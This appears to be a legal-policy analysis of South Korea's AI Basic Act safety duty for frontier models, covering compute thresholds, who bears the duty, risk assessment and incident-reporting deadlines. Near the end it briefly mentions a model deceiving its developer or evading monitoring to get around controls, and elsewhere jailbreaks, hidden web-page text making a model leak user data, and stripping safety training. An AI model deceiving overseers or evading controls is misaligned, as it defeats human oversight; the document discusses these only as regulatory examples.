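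Baker Botts does not explain the empirical or statistical method. A company most likely measures a sample of the computation and extrapolates. Software can count the operations in a single training step, one round of adjusting the weights. If a thousand measured steps average 5 x 10^19 FLOP and the whole run has two million steps, the total is 10^26. The sample includes details that the formula leaves out, but the result is reliable only if the measured steps resemble the rest. Reinforcement learning steps may not, because the length of the attempts varies.

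Hardware logs record how many chips ran, for how long and at what share of their peak speed (the utilisation). To calculate training compute, the company multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the utilisation and the time in seconds. For example, a developer might train a hypothetical "Model M" on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster would perform 4 x 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 x 10^24 a day. Model M would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold on day 3 and Korea's 10^26 threshold on day 29. A 90-day run would total 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP.

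Utilisation is the weak point of this method. At 35 per cent, Model M would pass 10^26 on day 34, and at 45 per cent on day 26. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, whose peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, those hours would amount to 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives 3.8 x 10^25, so the chips must have run at about a third of their peak. A company that did not allow for utilisation would have put the model above the Korean threshold.

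Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who uses the speed for the wrong format gets a total that is off by a factor of about two. Under the threshold, an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, the same as a 16-bit operation, although it is less precise.

These errors hardly matter for a model trained with 5 x 10^26 FLOP or 10^25. At 9 x 10^25, the choice of method could decide whether the model passes the threshold, and its developer has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lower figure. Under the EU's 30 per cent margin, companies at least know how accurate they have to be. Neither Baker Botts nor Bae, Kim & Lee mentions a Korean equivalent.

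### Models above the threshold

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for the safety duty. Officials had presented the duty as the first of its kind in any country's law.

Outside estimates of training compute differ considerably from the government's view. In late March 2026, Epoch AI's database listed estimates of about 5 x 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 x 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both models came out in 2025, well before the government gave its view.

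| Model | Developer | Training compute | Basis | Share of the Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 x 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate | 500% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8 x 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate | 380% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP | Meta's figure; also the formula | 38% |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | about 2 x 10^24 FLOP | The formula | 2% |

Jie's article gives no reasons for the government's belief, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. MSIT may have relied on what developers had disclosed. Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published the total training compute for these models, so Epoch AI infers it from facts such as the size of the company's cluster and the length of the run. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

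An error that large seems unlikely. xAI said it trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and Model M passes 10^26 FLOP in under a month with half as many. xAI's launch material showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training, so even a company that left out all the reinforcement learning would still count around 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP. If the government's statement is about compute alone, it would mean that no developer anywhere had yet used a cluster the size of Model M's on one model for a month.

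The technology and risk conditions may explain more. By January 2026, MSIT could reasonably have said that GPT-4.5 did not use the most advanced technology. OpenAI had written in the first version of the model's safety document that it was not a frontier model, and had withdrawn it from its paid service for developers in July 2025. The argument is weaker for Grok 4, which was among the strongest models in the world when xAI released it in July 2025. To exclude it, MSIT would have had to say either that it had become outdated in six months or that a chatbot with a very large audience posed no widespread and significant risk. Either position would leave few models for Article 32 to cover.

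Another possible explanation is that the officials were cautious. Naming a covered model in the first week would have meant telling a large American company that it had a duty whose rules MSIT had not finished writing.

MSIT does not appear to have named any company as covered since then. An August 2026 filing by BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, weakly suggests that few companies, if any, consider themselves covered. It describes the documentation and risk assessments under Article 32 as things that businesses "would need to prepare" and mentions no member that has already submitted results. However, BSA was asking for a delay, so it had a reason to stress future compliance burdens.

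The lack of an announcement does not show whether a company has submitted its results or considers itself exempt, because Article 32 does not require the company or the minister to publish the results. MSIT is also unlikely to test any company's claim while most investigations remain on hold.

Since the government's January statement that no model qualifies, developers have released stronger models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, which became subject to an American export control in June 2026. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. If the government still believes that no model qualifies, it must now believe this of a growing number of models, and the technology condition does not justify excluding the newest ones.

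The Korean government's national foundation model project supports domestic companies in building large general-purpose models with Korean technology. One of the largest of these models, SK Telecom's A.X K1, is a mixture of experts with 519 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion are active for each token. SK Telecom trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2 x 10^24 FLOP. Wrongly counting all 519 billion parameters would give 3.1 x 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but still less than a third of Korea's.

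The gap with the leading developers has become a political problem. Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that there were growing doubts about whether the project's models can compete with the best foreign ones. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, wanted to review whether the project remained viable and how Korea could narrow the gap. He cited the export control on Mythos 5 as a reason for Korea to keep its own ability to build frontier models.

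If Korea succeeds in this, its own companies will come under Article 32. A developer would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP with 1,000 of Model M's chips, about 290 days with 10,000, and 58 days with 50,000. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These chips are newer and faster than Model M's. Whether a Korean model passes the threshold therefore depends mainly on whether one company commits enough of its chips to a single training run.

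## Which companies carry the duty

Article 32 puts the safety duty on an "AI business operator", a term that covers thousands of companies that will never train a large model. MSIT's guidelines and 2026 draft Notice, but not the Act itself, limit the duty to the company that trained the model and some companies that modify one.

### Developers, deployers and users

Article 2(7) defines an AI business operator as a company, organisation, individual or state agency that does business related to the AI industry and is either a developer or a deployer. In the translation by CCIA (2025), a trade group for American technology companies, a developer "develops and provides" AI, while a deployer offers products or services using a developer's AI. One company can be both. Shin & Kim give the example of a firm that builds its own generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening.

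According to Eichen, the Decree and MSIT's guidelines add detail to these definitions. Developing an AI includes modifying it in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that outsources development may still be the developer if it has enough control over the design. A company that uses AI internally only for experiments, testing or reference is not a deployer.

A user is any business or consumer that receives an AI product or service, and the Act puts no duties on users. In Park's example, one company develops hiring software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to choose among job applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, the third company is a deployer and has duties towards the applicants. Under MSIT's guidelines, it is a user, and the other two companies have duties towards it. So in the EU a "deployer" is a company that uses AI in its own work, while in Korea, as MSIT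 reads the Act, it is a company that supplies AI to others. Park doubts that a Korean court would agree with the ministry, because the Act's phrase "by use of" fits the EU meaning better.

The dispute matters less for Article 32, because MSIT puts that duty on the developer that trained the AI. The Article's text is wider and covers any AI business operator, whether developer or deployer. Read literally, it would require a start-up that sells a travel app built on a covered American model to manage risks over the model's entire life. Only the guidelines exempt the start-up, and they do not bind a court. The 2026 draft Notice would make the exemption binding, but that rule, like the draft's counting rule, may exceed the minister's powers under Article 32(3). MSIT enforces the Article and chose the narrow reading, so it is unlikely to act against the start-up. The start-up's legal position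 would be more secure if the Assembly wrote that reading into the Act.

State agencies can be AI business operators, so public bodies are not exempt just for being public. The Act exempts defence and security AI only if it has no other purpose, a provision that a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, places in Article 4(2). A developer that sells one model to both the army and the public would presumably still be covered. Purely military models may get their own rules, since the presidential council on AI strategy decided in November 2026 to pursue separate legislation for defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

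### Substantial modification

BSA describes Article 3(1) of the 2026 draft Notice as placing the duty on the developer of covered AI and on any operator whose "substantial modification" turns an AI into covered AI. Such an operator takes on the whole duty.

Suppose company A trains a base model with 9 x 10^25 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so A has no duty. Company B obtains the model and fine-tunes it with another 2 x 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 x 10^26. If the modification is substantial and the modified model meets the technology and risk conditions, B must manage risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to MSIT. A still has no duty, although it used 82 per cent of the training compute.

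The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 lead to the opposite result. In the EU, the company responsible for a general-purpose model is its "provider". A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. B used 2 x 10^25, or 22 per cent of the original 9 x 10^25, so it would not become a provider. A would already have duties, because its model used nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 in training.

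If each modification is substantial and each finished model meets Korea's other two conditions, the two sets of rules give these results:

| Base model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Modification as share of base | Who has the duty in Korea (2026 draft Notice) | Who has systemic-risk duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 x 10^25 | 2 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^26 | 22% | Modifier | Base developer |
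| 9 x 10^25 | 4 x 10^25 | 1.3 x 10^26 | 44% | Modifier | Both |
| 4 x 10^25 | 5 x 10^25 | 9 x 10^25 | 125% | Nobody | Both |
| 2 x 10^26 | 2 x 10^25 | 2.2 x 10^26 | 10% | Base developer | Base developer |
| 2 x 10^26 | 1 x 10^26 | 3 x 10^26 | 50% | Base developer; modifier unclear | Both |

The EU compares the compute used for a modification with that of the original model, while Korea counts the total, which produces odd results near the threshold. A company that adds 10^24 FLOP, about one per cent, to a model trained with 9.95 x 10^25 takes on the duty unless MSIT decides that so small a change isn't substantial. A company that more than doubles the compute of a smaller model doesn't take on the duty if the total stays below the threshold.

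BSA's complaint that the draft leaves "substantial modification" undefined is fair, but few companies are at risk. At the price used earlier for an H100 chip, $2 an hour, a fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 and can push a model over the threshold only if it was already within 0.1 per cent of it. B's run would cost about $28 million, and a company that spends that much can afford legal advice.

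B's bigger problem is that developers rarely publish their compute totals, so it may not know A's and can't then tell whether its own run crosses 10^26. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier that cannot know or estimate the compute behind a systemic-risk model instead compares its own compute with one third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. BSA mentions no Korean equivalent.

MSIT's non-binding guidelines take yet another approach. According to Eichen, they give these examples of substantial modification: fine-tuning that changes a system's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, integration with high-impact AI, and deployment in a new environment that expands its use. Another listed example is "retaining" at least one third of the parameters, presumably a slip for "retraining".

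A test based on one third of the parameters is very different from one based on one third of the compute. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 4 x 10^18 FLOP and normally adjusts every parameter, so a run that costs a few dollars could count as substantial. Low-rank adaptation, a popular alternative, can change the model's behaviour about as much but would not meet the test, because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones, often less than one per cent as many.

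The guidelines also fit poorly with the 2026 draft Notice. Most of their examples need little compute, so they could hardly push a model past 10^26 FLOP and make more sense for a model that is already covered. Suppose company C takes a model trained with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^20 to remove its safety training. C may become responsible under the guidelines because it has changed the risk profile, but it has not turned anything into covered AI under the draft Notice because the model was already covered. MSIT could reply that C is itself a developer, since developing includes significant modification, but it is debatable whether removing safety training affects "performance". BSA objects that the draft does not explain how it relates to the guidelines, and that relationship could determine whether C is responsible.

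### Model or system

Whether Article 32 applies to models or systems also affects who carries the duty. Suppose a company builds a tutoring app around a covered model. If the duty attaches to the model, the model's developer carries it. If it attaches to the system, the app's maker could count as the developer of a system whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. MSIT's guidelines put the duty on whoever did the training, which protects the app's maker.

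In October 2025, when the Decree was still a draft, CCIA argued that applying the threshold to systems would force companies to repeat the same risk assessment for every system built on one model. It proposed replacing "systems" with "base models" in the Decree and excluding fine-tuned versions. The final Decree puts the three conditions in binding text, as CCIA also requested, but it still applies to systems.

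BSA also wants the safety duty to attach to models. In December 2025 it told MSIT that the duties for high-impact AI should apply to systems instead. The two positions are consistent because the compute threshold is based on how a model was trained, while high-impact status depends on how a system is used, such as in hiring or medicine.

Considering systems as well as models has some merit, because a model that only answers questions in a chat window may become dangerous once a system lets it run code or make payments. Accidents also happen in the systems people use. A duty that covered only the model could end with the developer's laboratory tests. MSIT could put the duty on the model's developer and require it to assess the uses it can reasonably foresee. This would also spare app makers the repeated assessments that worry CCIA.

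CCIA's proposal to exclude fine-tuned models is harder to defend. In the example of A and B, it would leave no company responsible for a model trained with 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP. A developer could also avoid the duty by stopping its base run at 9.9 x 10^25 FLOP and calling all later training fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

BSA's strongest objection is that B would have to document the whole model despite knowing less about it than A. Article 32 requires a company to deal with risks across the AI's entire life, including the training of the base model, in which B took no part. Fine-tuning the model does not give B access to A's training data, evaluation results or list of known limitations.

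BSA somewhat overstates how little B can know. B can test the finished model for dangerous abilities without seeing the training data, as outside testers do, but it cannot easily find out what A already knows, such as which tests the model failed before A patched it.

BSA proposes that a company that modifies a model should answer only for risks from its own modification, and that those risks should not automatically fall on the base developer. Each part is reasonable alone, but together they would mean that nobody has to assess the risks already in A's model, because that model is below the threshold and B's duty would cover only its own changes. A recital in the EU's AI Act contains a similar limit for companies that modify general-purpose models, but there the original developer usually has duties too. Korea can't safely copy the limit unless it also places some duty on A.

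The least demanding option is to make A share its documentation and test results with B. MSIT has already tried something like this for high-impact AI. Article 26(3) of the September 2025 draft Decree let a deployer ask the developer for necessary information and required the developer to "endeavor to cooperate", according to CCIA. In December, BSA asked MSIT to delete Article 26(3), arguing that it confused the roles of developers and deployers. If the numbering had not changed between drafts, BSA was objecting to the kind of rule that would give a modifier the information it lacks.

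Park also thinks the Korean rules put responsibility in the wrong place, though mainly in the high-impact track, where the error runs in the opposite direction. The Act does not separate roles along the supply chain, and the guidelines make developers monitor AI and collect feedback in workplaces they do not control. This often benefits large companies that could protect themselves by contract. Park would give each duty to whoever can prevent the problem at the least cost, and reduce the developer's share once it loses control of the system. That principle suggests that A would answer for the data and the base training, and B for the fine-tuning and whatever it does with the result.

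Park's view has some official support. Item 34 of the presidential council's AI action plan directs MSIT to identify who is responsible after a material modification and to amend the Act to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Park sits on the council and chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the item, so this support is not independent. BSA expects MSIT's working group to consider which parties should carry the Article 32 duty.

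In September 2026 a smaller team began turning the group's discussions into draft articles (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The team may offer two or more versions of an article where opinion is sharply divided. On 16 November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, was still criticising the Act for leaving it unclear who bears which duties, according to ZDNet Korea.

Some lawmakers have proposed dividing duties by role in other parts of the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes a bill by Ahn Cheol-soo that would require developers to add machine-readable labels to AI output and require the services that use their AI to add labels people can recognise. None of the bills 안 describes would divide the Article 32 duties by role.

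### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to modify, put the most strain on these rules.

If the published model is below the threshold, its developer has no duty, and each modifier has to add its own compute to the developer's to see whether the total reaches the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need another 6.2 x 10^25, which would cost about $86 million at the same $2 an hour. Few companies would spend that on someone else's model. Modifiers would be at greater risk of reaching the threshold if developers published models trained with 8 or 9 x 10^25 FLOP, especially if they did not disclose the figure.

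If the published model is above the threshold, its developer carries the duty but can't fully perform it. The developer can assess the model before publication, but it can't monitor copies on other people's computers and may never hear of an accident. Park points out a similar difficulty in the high-impact guidelines, which expect developers to give deployers information and training, because the developer of a model on a public repository such as Hugging Face does not know who its deployers are. The council's action plan asks MSIT to adjust the duties for open-weight models where the deploying company is identifiable. This would help when a bank runs the model in its own service, but not when people download it anonymously.

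Company C, which removed a covered model's safety training, is the most worrying case. Removing it takes very little compute, so the 2026 draft Notice probably leaves the duty with the original developer, who may not know that C exists. If C is a hobbyist who shares the altered model for free, it may not count as an AI business operator, because the definition requires a business related to the AI industry. MSIT could improve this by stating in the final Notice that an operator who substantially raises the risk of a covered model takes on the duty for the altered version, but that rule would still not bind the hobbyist.

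### Foreign companies and the domestic agent

Most developers that could train a model past 10^26 FLOP are foreign. Cooley explains that Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A developer that trains such a model in Texas and sells access to Korean companies therefore falls under Article 32. Neither Cooley nor Eichen mentions a minimum number of Korean users. A developer could try to stay outside the Act by blocking Korean customers, but not if it has published the model's weights.

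CCIA argues that the compute threshold discriminates against American companies while excluding Korean and Chinese rivals, and that this could conflict with Korea's commitments under the World Trade Organization and its free trade agreement with the United States. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model that falls below the threshold because it was trained efficiently. The threshold is the same for every nationality, so a Korean company that trained a large enough model would be in the same position as OpenAI. CCIA prefers a test based on capabilities, which would cover DeepSeek but would probably still apply mostly to American companies, because they make most of the strongest models.

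Article 36 requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent, a representative with an address or place of business in Korea. It applies to an AI business operator that has neither of these in Korea and meets any one of the following conditions, which Article 29 of the Decree sets:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million).
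- It had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- It has already received a fine for violating a corrective order under the Act.

According to Shin & Kim, the agent represents and supports the company in submitting its Article 32 results to MSIT and in handling requests and measures concerning high-impact AI. The company itself still has to assess and reduce the risks. A company that fails to appoint an agent faces a fine of up to 30 million won.

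Cooley describes the agent as legally responsible for answering government inquiries and safety reports. In December 2025, BSA asked MSIT to clarify that an agent is only a point of contact and is not liable for what the company does. It also wanted the revenue test to count only revenue from Korean users. Currently, a software company with worldwide sales of 1 trillion won needs an agent even if it has only a handful of Korean customers. The scope of the revenue test makes little difference for Article 32, since a developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is usually large or soon will be.

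The safety duty can still cover a developer that does not need an agent. Three of the four conditions for needing an agent are based on the previous year, and the fourth requires an earlier fine. A new laboratory could raise a billion dollars from investors, train a model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and launch it worldwide in March. If it had no revenue or users the year before, it would not need an agent until the following year. Article 32 would still apply to it, and MSIT would have to pursue it abroad.

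## What the duty requires: risk management, submissions and incident reports

Article 32 requires a company to manage risks and handle incidents, and to submit the results of both to the minister. MSIT's non-binding safety guidelines and the 2026 draft Notice explain how to do this.

The safety guidelines cover "reasonably foreseeable" risks, incident response and submission procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. MSIT took comments on a September 2025 draft for about four months before finalising them. Chambers and Partners' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry* notes that the transparency guidelines changed the most in that time. Accounts of the September draft are therefore probably still a fair guide to the safety guidelines.

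### Identifying, assessing and mitigating risks

Under the guidelines, as Eichen describes them, a company begins by listing systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and ways people could misuse the AI. It draws on research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

This list is broader than the ones most frontier developers use. The safety frameworks that American companies publish focus on a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Korea would also require these companies to check, for example, whether their chatbots write weaker job references for women. The 2026 draft Notice is equally broad, defining "risk", in BSA's translation, as "the likelihood that a person's life, body, or fundamental rights will be infringed", combined with the severity of the potential harm. An engineered epidemic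 and a leaked medical record both fit that definition and differ only in severity, so the company has to decide which matters more.

The developer decides which risks to put first at the assessment step. The guidelines list severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability among the factors, but Eichen mentions no formula for combining them, and they can produce different rankings. Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model enables an attack that kills 50,000 people. It also expects the model's wrong answers about medicines to kill ten people a year. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 50 expected deaths a year from the attack, which puts the attack first. The medical errors come first if the developer considers only likelihood or frequency. They are also more manageable, because the developer can stop the model from recommending doses, whereas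 filters against a determined attacker are hard to build. The factors support either order, so two companies with identical models could reasonably submit different priorities.

The company must document its assessments and update them every quarter. The assessors must come from several disciplines and work independently of the development, business and marketing teams. This keeps the decision away from people with an interest in an early launch, but the assessors can still be company employees, and they depend on the development team for much of what they know about the model.

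To mitigate risks, the company ranks them by severity and likelihood and plans measures against each. More serious risks must go through a more demanding approval process. For instance, a team leader might approve a new filter for offensive jokes, while measures against pathogen design might need the chief executive's signature. Afterwards the company repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked.

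Some risk always remains after mitigation, and neither Eichen nor Baker Botts reports a limit on how much is acceptable. If the second assessment shows that a model is still dangerous, the company has to record this and plan further measures, but the guidelines do not clearly forbid release. The word "mitigate" in Article 32 does little to set a limit, since cutting a 10 per cent chance of disaster to 9 per cent is also mitigation. MSIT could object that the remaining risk was unreasonable, but it would have no agreed standard to cite.

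A fixed numerical risk limit would be hard to justify, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic very accurately. MSIT could instead require each company to state its own limit in advance and hold back any model that exceeds it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes roughly this approach: signatories define what risk they will accept and commit not to proceed with a model that fails their criteria. A company could still choose a lenient limit, but it would have to defend that limit before it knew its test results.

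The guidelines include red-teaming as a way to find risks, and the September 2025 draft contained good practices for it. In July 2026 MSIT also issued a guideline on operating AI red teams. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026) reports that the ministry's reason was that conventional security frameworks do not handle threats to AI well. A covered company could use the guideline to look for security holes, such as a model revealing a user's data after reading hidden text on a web page. The company would need other tests for bias or bad medical advice, which occur without an attacker.

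### The system for handling incidents

The second safety duty covers safety incidents. Under the guidelines, a company defines what counts as a safety incident for its AI and continuously monitors for incidents and early warning signs. It appoints a dedicated response team drawn from several disciplines. The team is independent of the company's business interests and can call on outside experts. The company also writes procedures for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards.

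Everyone involved in the system's lifecycle must have suitable training in these procedures. At a large developer, that could be thousands of people, including staff who answer customer complaints. The broad requirement is sensible because a complaint is often the first sign of a fault, and an untrained employee may treat it as a routine request for help.

Under the September 2025 drafts, as Baker Botts summarises them, companies would also be expected to stop a faulty release or roll it back to an earlier version when necessary, notify users and review the incident afterwards. A developer can roll back a model only if it runs on the developer's own servers. After the review, the company would update its list of risks and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

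The drafts expected companies to keep records and cooperate with checks. Baker Botts gives a five-year retention period for high-impact AI but none for covered AI. The omission could matter if a harm came to light two years after release. MSIT would want the quarterly assessments from before and after the launch, but would probably have only those the company had submitted.

Companies can build on existing frameworks. The September drafts related their requirements to the EU's AI Act, to a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to Korean technical standards. For the 2026 draft Notice, BSA wants MSIT to state expressly that companies may rely on existing cybersecurity procedures to deal with residual risk and prevent a recurrence. It names NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard on security incidents. These would work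 well for a stolen password or a hacked server but less well when a model causes harm through an ordinary mistake, so MSIT should accept them only for the incidents they suit.

### Submitting results to the minister

Article 32(2) sets no deadline for submitting the results. MSIT has proposed or recommended deadlines in three documents:

| Event | 2025 draft Notice | Safety guidelines (January 2026) | 2026 draft Notice |
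|---|---|---|---|
| Company establishes that its AI is covered | Submission within 3 months | Submission within 3 months | No deadline mentioned by BSA |
| Change that raises risk, or a new risk | Submission within 1 month | Submission within 1 month | No deadline mentioned by BSA |
| Passage of time | Yearly submission | No yearly submission mentioned by Eichen | No deadline mentioned by BSA |
| Safety incident | Report within 7 days, for serious incidents | First report within 24 hours | First report within 24 hours |

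In its comments, BSA criticizes the incident deadlines in the 2026 draft Notice at length but does not object to a submission timetable. The most likely explanation is that the draft keeps the three-month and one-month periods, which companies had already seen in the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a company that concluded on 1 February 2027 that its AI was covered would submit its first results by 1 May. If it discovered a new risk on 20 June, it would submit again by 20 July. The three-month period for the first results starts when the company reaches its own conclusion, so a company that takes longer to decide gets a later deadline.

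How often the one-month rule applies depends on what counts as a new risk. Users of large chatbots constantly find new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). If each one counted as a new risk, a company would be submitting results all the time. It will probably treat most jailbreaks as instances of a risk it has already listed, and submit results only when it finds something different, such as a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed.

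The yearly submission was a useful check on such judgments. Without it, a company that decides nothing has changed can submit once and never again, and MSIT has no routine way to learn whether the company is still doing its quarterly assessments. MSIT could restore the yearly submission in the final Notice without adding much work for the company, which already has to keep the assessments up to date.

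The contents of a submission are also fairly open. Eichen describes them as documentation of both the risk management and the incident system. That could mean a few pages on procedures or the full results of every test for dangerous abilities. MSIT would learn far more from the test results, but it would also have to protect them, since a detailed record of how to make a model help with a weapon is dangerous.

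### What counts as a safety incident

The 2026 draft Notice defines an "AI-related safety incident" as a case where, because of "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause", a risk "is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. BSA finds this too vague and wants a list of specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage.

BSA complains that it is unclear whether an infringement of a person's "body" has to involve physical harm. This is partly a translation problem, because the definition quoted in the Korean version of BSA's comments uses *sinche-ui anjeon* ("bodily safety"), which points fairly clearly to physical harm. How severe the harm must be is still an open question.

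The complaint about fundamental rights is stronger. BSA agrees that reportable incidents must meet a high threshold of severity, but objects that the draft would cover realised risks "regardless of their severity". The wording supports this objection, because "serious" applies only to public safety, and a risk counts as realised once someone's rights have suffered, however slightly. The Korean constitution protects a person's honour, so a chatbot that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft has arguably caused an incident. Suppose a covered chatbot gives 50 million answers a day and one in ten million contains such an accusation. The company would have five incidents a day and, with three reports for each, would file about 5,500 reports a year, which MSIT could not put to any use.

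It could avoid this by taking the definition from its own guidelines, under which an incident is an event with significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. The guidelines' threshold of significant impact applies to all four interests, whereas the draft's threshold applies to only one. BSA's list would be too narrow because it leaves out rights. A fault that exposed the private conversations of a million users would not be reportable unless someone also suffered injury or a large financial loss, even though the guidelines give the unintended exposure of personal information as an example of an incident. Even the EU definition that BSA praises as "highly specific" includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

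BSA also warns that a broad definition may tempt companies to assess fewer risks, so that they have fewer incidents to report. But under the draft, leaving a risk off a company's list would not remove the duty to report, because whether a harm counts as a realised risk depends on the Notice's definition, not on that list. Companies instead have a reason to monitor less, because the reporting period starts only when they become aware of an incident.

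The meaning of "malfunction" is also unclear. The Korean word, *jangae*, usually means a fault or an outage. A language model that invents a fact, or that gives a persuasive user instructions for making a poison, has not broken down in that sense, since the same process produces its good answers. A company could argue that neither case is a malfunction. MSIT could reply that both come from "a similar cause", and the guidelines would support it because their examples include harmful or illegal outputs. The final Notice should settle the point, because misuse is one of the main reasons for regulating frontier models.

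Near misses fall outside the definition. If a model evades its developer's monitoring during ordinary use and nobody is hurt, no risk has been realised and the developer does not have to report it. California's law covers some near misses, since its "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The worst outcomes from covered AI have not yet happened anywhere, so near misses may be the most useful reports a regulator can receive.

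### The deadlines in a worked case

Article 8(3) of the 2026 draft Notice requires three reports. The company must notify MSIT within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. Within seven days of that first report it must describe its initial response, and within 15 days it must submit a final report. BSA's English text is slightly unclear on whether the 15 days follow the seven, but the Korean version counts both periods from the first report. The final report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures (including removal of the remaining risk), and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

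In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a covered model on Monday 8 March 2027, and the new version sometimes misplaces the decimal point in doses of liquid medicine. About one in 400 of its answers on this subject gives a dose ten times too high.

- On Wednesday a parent in Busan follows the advice of a pharmacy app that uses the model, and a child goes to hospital with an overdose. The app's maker hears about it that day.
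- On Thursday at 16:00 the app's maker complains to the developer's support desk about wrong doses and mentions the child.
- On Friday at 10:00 the developer's engineers reproduce the fault.
- On the following Monday, 15 March, at 11:00, the hospital confirms that the overdose made the child ill.

The case is reportable on any reading because a fault in the AI has physically harmed someone. BSA objects that the draft doesn't make clear whether a company becomes aware of an incident when it first suspects one, when it reasonably believes one has occurred, or when it has confirmed one. The answer changes the dates by about four days.

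| Awareness begins with | First report due | Initial-response report due | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion (Thursday, 16:00) | Friday 12 March, 16:00 | 19 March | 27 March |
| Reasonable belief (Friday, 10:00) | Saturday 13 March, 10:00 | 20 March | 28 March |
| Confirmation (Monday, 11:00) | Tuesday 16 March, 11:00 | 23 March | 31 March |

BSA wants the duty to begin only once an incident is confirmed. Here the developer would know from Friday that its model was recommending dangerous doses, but could wait until Tuesday to tell MSIT. A slower investigation would also delay the reporting deadline. Starting the duty at the first suspicion would be unfair to developers, since support desks receive many mistaken complaints. Starting it at reasonable belief is the best of the three options. The EU's rules on high-risk AI similarly require a report once the provider has established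 a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident.

The 24-hour deadline seems workable in this case. The developer at first only has to report that an incident has occurred, and by Saturday it could describe the fault in a paragraph. Other apps may be using the same version of the model, so early notice could protect people if MSIT passes the warning on. BSA does not mention any duty on MSIT to do so. If the ministry only files the report, giving the developer a few more days would make little difference to anyone's safety.

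BSA is right that Korea would be stricter than other jurisdictions, but the EU deadlines it cites apply to high-risk AI systems, which resemble Korea's high-impact AI more than its covered AI. Those deadlines are 15 days in general, ten days when someone may have died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

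California allows 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. From 2027, large developers in New York will have 72 hours (김, 2026, *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*).

Korea combines the shortest deadline with the broadest definition of an incident. California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the overdose would not be one, because a single poisoned child is far below the law's catastrophic scale and nobody lost control of the model. The 2026 draft Notice sets the same deadline for reporting the defamation of a shopkeeper as for reporting a death. MSIT could keep 24 hours for threats to life and allow 72 hours or a week for everything else. The 2025 draft Notice gave companies seven days, but the 24-hour deadline was in the guidelines by January 2026.

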